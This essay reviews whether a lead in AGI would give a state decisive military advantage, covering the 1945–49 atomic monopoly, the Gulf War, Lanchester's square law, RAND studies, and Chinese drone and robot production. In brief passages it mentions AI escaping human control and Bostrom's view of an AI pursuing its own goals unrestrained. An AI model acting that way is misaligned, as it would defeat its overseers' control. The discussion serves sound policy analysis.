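# The claim that leading in AGI brings overwhelming military advantage

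## What a decisive military advantage means

The United States develops the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), while China leads in making drones and robots. Writers disagree about which of these strengths would count for more if the two countries went to war. Some expect that advanced AI alone would let the country that had it first defeat a rival, regardless of the size of the rival's forces and industry, and perhaps despite its nuclear weapons. Critics expect AI to improve armed forces, as radar and jet engines did, but to leave a large industrial power with a nuclear arsenal about as hard to conquer as it is today.

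The prospect of a decisive military advantage matters for policy well before anyone builds AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in defence, warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that merely expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive an all-out race, which they consider a serious danger to the United States.

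### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it in nearly the same way. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

In practice, writers use "AGI" for both human-level and superhuman systems. Jim Mitre (2025) does so in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony for RAND to a US Senate subcommittee. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), uses the term even more broadly, for everything from present language models to superintelligence, so that his objections apply to every version of the military claim. Fearon also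 doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since he considers "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition. The level of ability a writer assumes matters because a machine as good as a competent engineer would do very different things for an army than one more capable than any living engineer.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its strategic importance comes largely from the number of copies, because the computers that trained the model could run millions of them, each at ten to a hundred times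 human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that would follow once AI systems do the work of improving AI. No one knows whether this will happen or how fast it would be. An AI lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A six-month lead would be a far greater advantage if six months brought progress that used to take a decade than if they brought only small improvements.

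The remaining terms come from military writing. Mass is the strength a country gets from the number of weapons it can field and replace. A country with mass can lose most of its drones in one month and have as many again the next. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. States secure it by hiding and moving their nuclear weapons in submarines, on trucks and aboard bombers. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons matter less because of the size of the explosion than because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. The state therefore keeps that power even while it is losing the war on the ground.

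### From world domination to winning a war

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Either an AI system or a group of people could hold it. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists dangers of a divided world, including a single state gaining a decisive technological advantage, for instance through superintelligence, and using it to harm the rest of humanity.

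Domination is a demanding standard because a country that can wreck the world cannot necessarily rule it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. The standard also depends on the opposition, so technology that would have let a country conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

The military claim is narrower than Bostrom's idea. It concerns a state that aims to defeat a rival's armed forces. The state need not govern the planet afterwards or stay ahead forever. A decisive advantage in this sense is a military lead large enough for the state to defeat a rival, whatever the rival's other strengths, while suffering little harm itself. A state that could annihilate its rival but would lose its own cities in return therefore does not have a decisive advantage.

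Clear historical examples are hard to find. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men with superior technology defeated millions. Others answered that disease had caused many of the deaths and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if those changes took the world by surprise, but without them he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

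### Three claims of rising strength

People who predict that AI will transform war may be making any of these claims:

1. Better AI improves a military. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this, Fearon included, and Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring its developer military advantages of some kind.
2. The first country to reach AGI might gain a sudden edge, perhaps a temporary one. Mitre treats this as a possibility to plan for, under the name "wonder weapon", and Amodei's 2024 essay urges democracies to seek a lead of this sort.
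3. The leader would dominate completely, even against nuclear forces. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds this in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

Amodei has since moved towards the language of complete dominance. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. RAND's position is more conditional. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept that AI equal to or better than humans is technically credible, and think that a government which assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready when it arrived.

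Evidence for the modest claim does not establish the stronger ones. If AI made drones much better at finding their targets, it would improve an army. It would give a sudden edge only if the improvement reached the field before the rival could copy or counter it, and complete dominance only if it also came with some way to find or stop nearly every nuclear weapon the rival owns. The political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts the first step but doubts the next. He told ChinaTalk, in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, that he has long been extremely bullish on AI for national defence, but he questions the assumption that AGI is binary, a line that a country crosses and then at once solves military problems it could not solve before.

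### How the United States offset Soviet numbers

American planners have used better technology to counter a larger army before. In the early 1950s NATO credited the Soviet Union with about 175 divisions. The allies set a target of 96 in 1952 but soon found that they could not afford it. President Eisenhower's "New Look" of 1953 relied instead on nuclear weapons, including small ones for use on the battlefield. The Pentagon later called this the first offset strategy. It depended on a large American lead in nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had reached rough parity, so the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe mattered again.

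Harold Brown, defence secretary from 1977, and William Perry, his head of research and engineering, then pursued a second offset. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had well over twice as many tanks in central Europe as NATO. Brown and Perry funded stealth aircraft, guided weapons and airborne radar that could detect armoured columns far behind the front. They wanted to make each shot more effective rather than match the Pact's numbers. The Soviet army never faced these weapons. Their first large test came in 1991 against Iraq, which lacked the Soviet Union's industry and nuclear forces, so the Gulf War is weak evidence of how they would have performed in Germany. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a third offset, which was aimed at China and Russia and gave autonomous systems a major role.

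These strategies are good precedents for the claim that technology can make up for smaller numbers, at least for a time. They were meant to persuade the Soviet Union that attacking Western Europe was not worthwhile. None of them gave the United States a way to defeat the Soviet Union with only small losses.

### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. This monopoly is the closest historical test of the stronger claims about decisive military advantage, and it gave the United States surprisingly little power to compel other countries.

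Two atomic bombs, together with the Soviet entry into the war, brought about Japan's surrender in August 1945, though Japan had already lost its fleet and was close to defeat. The next month James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London expecting the American monopoly on the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made no important concessions, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next few years Stalin imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the planes he sent could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal kept the city supplied until Stalin lifted the blockade.

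The American nuclear monopoly may have done more to deter the Soviet Union than to compel it. Washington cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of the war, yet the much larger Soviet army stayed where it was. Soviet forces also did not shoot down the planes of the Berlin airlift. Historians still argue over how much of this restraint the bomb explains, since Stalin may never have meant to march west.

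Diplomacy also failed. Even when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it could not secure an agreement that would have kept the bomb out of Soviet hands. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) observes that many early proposals for international control began by noting that nuclear energy could power cities as well as destroy them. Under the American proposal, the Baruch plan of 1946, an international agency would take charge of atomic energy, the United States would eventually give up its bombs, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused. According to *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's retelling of a chapter of Bostrom's book, Stalin saw that America's friends could easily outvote him.

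The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, though some eminent people thought it should consider doing so, among them the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom attributes this restraint mostly to human reluctance. States seldom stake everything on a gamble, coalitions may split over how to use a victory, and destroying some twenty Soviet cities would have done immense moral and political damage. Bostrom argues that an AI system pursuing its own goals might face none of these restraints. A state with a superior AI would still face most of them, unless the AI made victory nearly bloodless. This is one reason the definition of a decisive advantage should account for the damage involved in winning.

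Reluctance is only part of the explanation, because it is doubtful that an attack would have worked. The American stockpile held about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee of officers under the air force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to strike seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect surrender, and it thought that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group similarly argued that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might only have led it to advance across the rest of Europe. The monopoly therefore fell short of a decisive advantage even against a country with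 no atomic bomb, partly because of mass.

Both sides of the AI dispute cite the nuclear age as a precedent. Aschenbrenner compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of the atomic bomb, as a moment when those who have the new technology dominate everyone else. He would presumably reply to the Harmon committee that the United States had too few bombs in 1949, and that AI could supply far more weapons. Fearon points to the period after the American nuclear monopoly ended, when each side could strike back and thousands of extra warheads gave neither the power to conquer. The years before 1949 don't show which of them is right, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear forces then for a technological leader to disarm.

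The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, recounts how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the explosion on paper filters, and how some senior officials would not believe the result until they saw further intelligence. A rival's first superintelligence would leave no fallout to collect, so a government might keep relying on a lead it had already lost.

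## The case that an AI lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a steady supply of new weapons, along with factories that could build them in enormous numbers. The atomic monopoly gave the United States only one new weapon and, until 1949, few copies of it. A country can fall behind in one or two technologies such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up the difference elsewhere, but Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that no other strength could make up for lacking superintelligence.

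### From automated research to billions of drones

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, its owner could run billions of copies, each smarter than the best human scientist and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. In his example, an army repeating the twentieth century at that pace would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. A rival two years behind would always be fighting with equipment from the previous era.

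He expects the new weapons to include hacking good enough to cripple much of an enemy's forces. Hacking could arrive before any new hardware because software needs no factory, and it is the part of the argument with the most evidence so far. Amodei regards Claude Mythos Preview, a model his company built, as proof that AI models now have strategic consequences for nations, because it could disrupt finance, infrastructure and national security. However, disrupting a bank is much easier than shutting down an army.

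Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics next, after which robots would staff factories and build more robots. The resulting very fast growth in physical output is called an industrial explosion. He thinks the leader's economy could grow by tens of per cent a year and would dwarf its rivals' within a decade at most. The leader could then field millions of missile interceptors and "billions of drones".

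Aschenbrenner thinks the leader would end up with better weapons and more of them, so his argument does not depend on a few advanced weapons beating many simple ones. In his view, a rival's larger industry would protect that rival only until the leader's robots had built a bigger one.

How soon that would happen depends heavily on the rate of growth. An economy that grows by 30 per cent a year expands by about 70 per cent in two years. If a rival started with twice as many factories and began its own rapid growth two years after the leader, the leader would still be behind when the rival's growth rate caught up. Drone production could grow much faster than a whole economy. If it doubled every six months, the leader would be making sixteen times as many drones after two years as at the start. No large industrial economy has sustained either rate for long. At the slower rate, a leader with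 a short head start would need better weapons to win.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in 1991, and that a couple of years would bring complete dominance. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of months might be enough, because roughly human-level systems could become far superior ones in that time. The leading country might then win before its industry had grown. It could shut down the enemy's forces by hacking, threaten every opposing leader with swarms of small drones, or develop new biological weapons. The last two would work mainly by terror, and the United States found it hard to make other countries obey through fear even when it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949.

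He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down, but argues that a decisive advantage would not require godlike powers.

He also does not assume that the leader will be American. In a decade, he writes, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity hardly grew. The largest AI training centres might need 100 gigawatts, so China could plausibly outbuild the United States in the computers that produce superintelligence. It could also steal American algorithms, or a finished model, from laboratories whose security he considered hopeless in 2024. His essay is in large part a warning that China might win. But the same ability to build would help China in an industrial explosion, so an American lead in AI is a less secure route to greater numbers than the argument first suggests.

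### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and by his account the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the coalition's victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

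In *Victory Misunderstood*, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) argues instead that new technology produced such low losses only in combination with a large gap in skill. He also disputes that the armies were evenly matched. The coalition had 795,000 troops and clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole. But the Iraqis also lost badly in several of the main battles where they had equal or greater numbers, which helps Aschenbrenner's case.

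The Battle of 73 Easting is the best documented of these. On 26 February 1991, an American cavalry regiment met a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, in a sandstorm. One American troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Americans had thermal sights and could see Iraqi vehicles through the sand, while the Iraqis had simpler sights and could not see the Americans.

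Equipment alone does not seem to explain such results, since units with older equipment should then have suffered more. Two divisions of US Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks almost always lost to a practised opposing force that simulated the Republican Guard's Soviet-designed T-72s.

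Biddle points to the Iraqis' mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand didn't stop shells, and on a flat plain the piles showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi observation posts gave no warning of the attack. During weeks of bombing, crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many were outside them when the Americans arrived.

The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built a detailed computer simulation of the battle. It allowed researchers to change the conditions and fight it again:

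| Simulated conditions | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle: full US technology, Iraqis poorly dug in and without warning | 2 |
| Iraqis well dug in, but without warning | 5 |
| Iraqis warned, but poorly dug in | about 2 |
| Iraqis well dug in and warned | almost 50 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, US without thermal sights | 16 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, US without thermal sights or command of the air | 40 |
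| Both Iraqi mistakes, full US technology, but US vehicles strung out on the approach | more than 25 |

In that run, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles, more than 70 per cent of their force, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Tanks in proper positions stayed below ground level until their own crews saw a target, so the thermal sights could not detect them at long range.

The simulations weaken the Gulf War as a precedent for defeating China. Even a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons might not bring victory with few losses if Chinese units hid well, kept watch and fought competently. How well they would fight is uncertain. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents on the war mention the need for better personnel but focus on joint operations and overlook how much superior skill contributed to the victory.

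Other runs of the simulation support Aschenbrenner. Correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped the simulated Iraqis, and Biddle concludes that better technology leaves a defender less room for error. A lead equal to a century of progress might leave none. AI might also supply some of the skill, by planning operations and controlling drones that never tire or panic. A simulation of one tank battle cannot settle whether such a lead would be decisive, because digging in defeats thermal sights but might do little against weapons not yet invented.

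The war also gives a reason to distrust confident forecasts of any kind. Every published prediction of coalition casualties was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten. The forecasters were studying existing armies just before a war, which is much easier than predicting what superintelligence would do to armies that do not exist yet.

### Amodei and the entente strategy

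In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei fears that AI will strengthen propaganda and surveillance, both useful to dictators, but he says little about weapons. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. His "current guess" at a remedy is what he calls an entente strategy.

Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. It would secure its chip supply, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better to accept the same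 bargain than to compete with a stronger opponent. At best the coalition would turn its temporary lead into a lasting one, which Amodei calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The plan could work without a fully decisive advantage. The coalition would need only enough strength to make competition look pointless, but its adversaries would have to believe that its lead would last long enough to matter.

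Amodei says in a footnote that the name "entente strategy" comes from a forthcoming RAND paper that laid out roughly the same plan. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. The physicist Max Tegmark still links the strategy to both RAND and Amodei in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, and calls it fundamentally flawed.

Amodei wrote much more about war in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled a "country of geniuses" and they had nothing equivalent. He compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. His main example is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by powerful AI and coordinated across the world by an even more powerful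 system. AI would also help engineers make the drones more agile, harder to jam and quicker to build. He thinks such a swarm could defeat any military in the world.

Amodei argues that if the other side built drones too, it could not match the leader's in quality or quantity without comparable AI. On this view the military balance depends on the balance in AI, where he fears a runaway lead because each generation of AI can help build the next. He gave this effect less weight in 2024, when he expected it to be smaller than people might imagine. His comparison with mice describes a country with no powerful AI. China would more likely have a somewhat older version of what the United States had, and it is much less obvious that such a rival would be helpless.

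In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei considers a rival that is merely behind. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence work. He compares Marines with medieval swordsmen in discussing this scenario.

That is a bolder comparison than Aschenbrenner's. Roughly five centuries of technology separate the swordsmen from the Marines, while Aschenbrenner puts the gap between Iraq and the coalition at 20 or 30 years. Amodei does not explain how three years of AI progress would open such a wide gap. Ten million geniuses working on drone manufacture could design better drones and factories, but people or robots would still have to build them. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what smarter AI could achieve.

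The 2026 version of the coalition is more openly military. Its members would remain sovereign but defend one another, and together they would produce enough drones, cyberdefences and secure computing power. The coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

Amodei is more cautious than Aschenbrenner, usually writing that AI "could" have these effects, while Aschenbrenner often writes that it will. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear power, while Amodei says only that he is not totally sure deterrence would hold. Amodei also fears the weapons he wants democracies to have. A drone army needs very few people to carry out orders, so a handful of officials could turn it against their own citizens. He would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and put those meant for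 foreign enemies under court and legislative oversight.

Both men have a financial interest in AI, Aschenbrenner through the investment fund he runs and Amodei through his company. Both would use a decisive lead mainly to obtain a settlement without fighting, and neither proposes a war of conquest. Once an American victory in the race was certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and against the spread of superintelligence.

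### RAND's conditional version

The strong claim has also appeared in American military publications. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, predicts that AI beyond human ability will arrive within about a decade and immediately transform war. It describes AGI as the ultimate asymmetric weapon, surpassing even nuclear weapons. It also holds that conventional military frameworks could not contain or manage AGI. If so, it is hard to see how a government would use AGI to its own advantage.

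Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, researchers at RAND, claim much less. In a February 2025 paper, they described five national security problems that AGI might cause, and wrote that a "cloud of uncertainty" hid both the timing of AGI and the world that would follow. Mitre presented the five problems to the Senate in March. He asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, all as capable as the top one per cent of humans.

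One of the five problems is the wonder weapon, or sudden first-mover edge. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defences that it makes possible a "splendid first cyber strike", which would disable the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyberattack. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the enemy's whole arsenal before it can fire. A country hit by such a cyber strike would still have its army and missiles, unless the attack reached those as well, so even RAND's most dramatic example falls short of a fully decisive advantage.

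Mitre also describes a slower change in the balance of power, which he calls a systemic shift. As several armed forces adopted AGI, it could change whether hiding forces is easier than finding them, whether precision beats mass, and whether commanders should centralize decisions or delegate them. He notes that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more for militaries than inventing it first. A country could reach AGI first and still lose ground to a rival that reorganized its forces faster. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would also handle the reorganization, but generals and legislatures would still have to approve the changes.

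The remaining problems would give the leader reasons to worry about its own success. AGI might help amateurs make dangerous weapons, or escape human control, in which case the lead would be of little use to the leader. The race might also cause a war. Mitre warns that governments' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology, since a government that expects to fall permanently behind may strike early.

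RAND saw a mild form of this effect in exercises that asked participants how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

In a video accompanying his testimony, Mitre urges the government to let military operators experiment with AI, to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon, and to plan in case China gets ahead. This advice suits a danger of unknown size, since he says that AGI "might" produce such a weapon and does not predict that the leader would dominate everyone else. Frelinger and Mueller move further from the entente strategy, stating that their plan is not a strategy for winning the race to advanced AI. They want the United States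 to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster whether or not it reached AGI first.

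## Whether better AI can beat greater numbers

Frelinger and Mueller also helped to write *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how AI would change the fighting itself. The study divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyberattack against cyberdefence. It describes its assessments of how AI would affect each contest as preliminary, because researchers have only begun to study the question. It recommends that the US military use AI to build mass, deceive enemies, delegate command and make networks that can survive an attack. This would be a large change for the United States, which has tried since the 1950s to offset its enemies' numbers with better technology.

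### Why numbers count twice

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts the study's main example, an air battle between 300 advanced autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper drones. The drones win, although each is only a ninth as lethal as a fighter.

The result follows from the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the start of the First World War. Under this law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' strength is 1 × 950² = 902,500. The difference stays the same throughout the battle, so the drones still have a strength of 92,500 when the last fighter is lost. Each drone has a quality of 1, so the number of drones left is the square root of 92,500, or about 304.

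Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. At the start, the fighters shoot down almost three drones for every fighter lost, but the drones still lose a slightly smaller share of their force each minute, and this difference grows as the battle goes on. Because quality counts only once, a force outnumbered three to one needs nine times the enemy's quality to be evenly matched, and a force outnumbered ten to one needs a hundred times.

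The ninefold edge has a precedent in the German Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. In 1945 it was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller plane. By the square law, slightly more than three Mustangs for each jet would have been enough to win. The RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

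They also expect AI to make large forces cheaper. A pilotless aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The J-20 would have to be about 22 times as lethal as each robot to justify its higher price.

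### What the square law leaves out

The law assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at every enemy, and that it switches to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. Nobody retreats, runs out of missiles or loses contact with headquarters. Small changes to these conditions, or to the forces, can reverse the result of RAND's battle:

| Conditions | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
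| 300 fighters, nine times as lethal, against 950 drones | Drones | 304 |
| The same forces meet in a series of one-on-one duels | Fighters | 194 |
| A cyberattack grounds 95 of the drones before the battle | Fighters | 94 |
| The fighters are 18 times as lethal | Fighters | 200 |
| There are 600 fighters | Fighters | 510 |

Real battles often don't meet the assumptions. Mustang pilots, for example, learned to attack the Me 262 during take-off and landing, when it was slow and its better engines were little help.

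People who expect AI to be decisive can accept the square law, because a leader with superior AI would try to avoid an even exchange of fire. It could ground some of the enemy's drones by hacking, or build more of its own. In RAND's battle, grounding one drone in ten would change the winner, and doubling the number of fighters would help far more than doubling their quality. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide both the hacking and the factories. But according to the RAND study, hacking may be less effective in the long run, since AI could also help programmers write software with fewer flaws.

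Aschenbrenner would also reject the ceiling of nine to one. The coalition's small losses in the Gulf War offer him some support, but the simulations of 73 Easting suggest that such one-sided results depended on Iraqi mistakes. This fits RAND's view that one-sided results require a weak opponent. Neither the Me 262 nor the Gulf War involved a lead as long as the century of progress Aschenbrenner expects.

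The RAND researchers expect less change in command, where a leader might hope that a brilliant AI general would outthink the enemy's commanders. They think armed forces will keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. Headquarters and the units at the front each lack some of what the other knows, and a smarter computer in either place would not supply the missing information.

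Amodei's drone swarm, which combines local and central control, would fit this pattern, but each drone would have to rely on its own computer if the enemy jammed its radio link. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, former US Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026) finds that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, while models that can reason are too slow for combat. A country with the best AI in the world in its data centres could therefore still have fairly simple AI in its cheapest weapons.

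### Who makes the drones and robots

China has a large head start in numbers. By Steckler's figures, Chinese companies supply more than 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and 90 per cent of those sold in the United States. China's output of civilian drones grew by 37.3 per cent in 2025, according to official statistics that Huanqiu reported.

The United States struggles to fill much smaller orders. In the RUSI commentary *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus, writes that the Pentagon's drone initiative ordered 22,320 systems but had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. He compares this with Ukraine, which built about 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025.

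Ukraine relies on cheap labour and Chinese parts to build its drones. American rules limit the use of Chinese parts in weapons, and Steckler cites a manufacturer who says these rules make drones a hundred times more expensive to build in the United States. China also makes at least 90 per cent of the permanent magnets that drone motors need, and has been tightening export controls on rare earths since 2025. The United States and its allies lead in the advanced chips that let a drone steer itself, but drones need more simple chips than advanced ones, and China is on course to control the market for simple chips.

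Better software can partly make up for having fewer drones. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300. Steckler cites a 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The square law does not describe weapons that can attack only once. For these, reaching the target five times as often has about the same effect as having five times as many drones. This is good evidence that AI can offset numbers, but the advantage is hard to keep because Russia has used the same American processors in its drones as Ukraine, buying them through grey markets.

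China also has far more factory robots than the United States. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, while the United States installed almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. In 2024, China had 2,027,000 robots at work and the United States had 393,700, according to the federation's earlier releases, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) and *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

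China's own production figure is higher still, at 773,074 industrial robots in 2025, up 28 per cent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*. The bureau probably counts more kinds of machine than the federation does, since its figure exceeds the federation's total for installations worldwide. Urbanski reports that in the much newer humanoid robot industry, the two leading Chinese firms each sold more than 5,000 robots in 2025, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500.

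### Who would gain from an industrial explosion

Aschenbrenner responds to such figures by arguing that robots would soon build far more factories than either country has now. But existing factories would have to build the first of those robots, and China has more factories.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought describe three phases of such growth. At first, AI would direct human workers. Later, robots would build more robots and factories without human help, and eventually machines would assemble products atom by atom. The first phase needs a large industrial workforce, which also favours China. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in this growth, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

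The answer depends on how quickly production can double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at past emergencies, including mobilization for the Second World War and Ukraine's drone industry. It estimates that a similar push could double the output of established kinds of robot every 10 to 16 months. If American robot installations doubled every ten months from their 2025 level, they would reach China's 2025 level in about two years and eight months. If China's installations meanwhile kept growing by 20 per cent a year, as they did in 2025, the United States would need almost three and a half years to catch up. That is longer than the one-to-three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

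Superintelligence might beat the wartime record easily. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that the physical economy could double every week, and at that rate the United States would close the gap in less than a month. Slow construction is a reason to doubt such growth, at least at the beginning. Epoch AI finds that a new factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and sometimes as little as six, but more than two years in most Western countries. An American lead of a year could end before the first new factory opened, unless AI also made building much faster or found ways to convert existing plants.

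If the United States built AGI first and China copied or stole a good enough model a year later, China could use it in a much larger industry. The United States would keep its advantage only if its newer AI ran factories so much better that this outweighed China's larger number of them, or if it could keep China from obtaining a good enough model at all.

### From a capable model to a working weapon

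CNAS argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which would sometimes prove unworkable. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University makes a similar argument in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026. Lohn expects AI to give decisive advantages in some tasks, but thinks that shortages of other things and the enemy's countermeasures will limit how many. Even a decisive advantage in one task may not be enough to win a war.

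Steckler identifies eight obstacles to putting AI into American weapons: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, integration with older systems, and oversight. AGI might solve many of the technical problems and shorten some of the tests. It would have less direct effect on the officers, officials and members of Congress who decide what the military buys.

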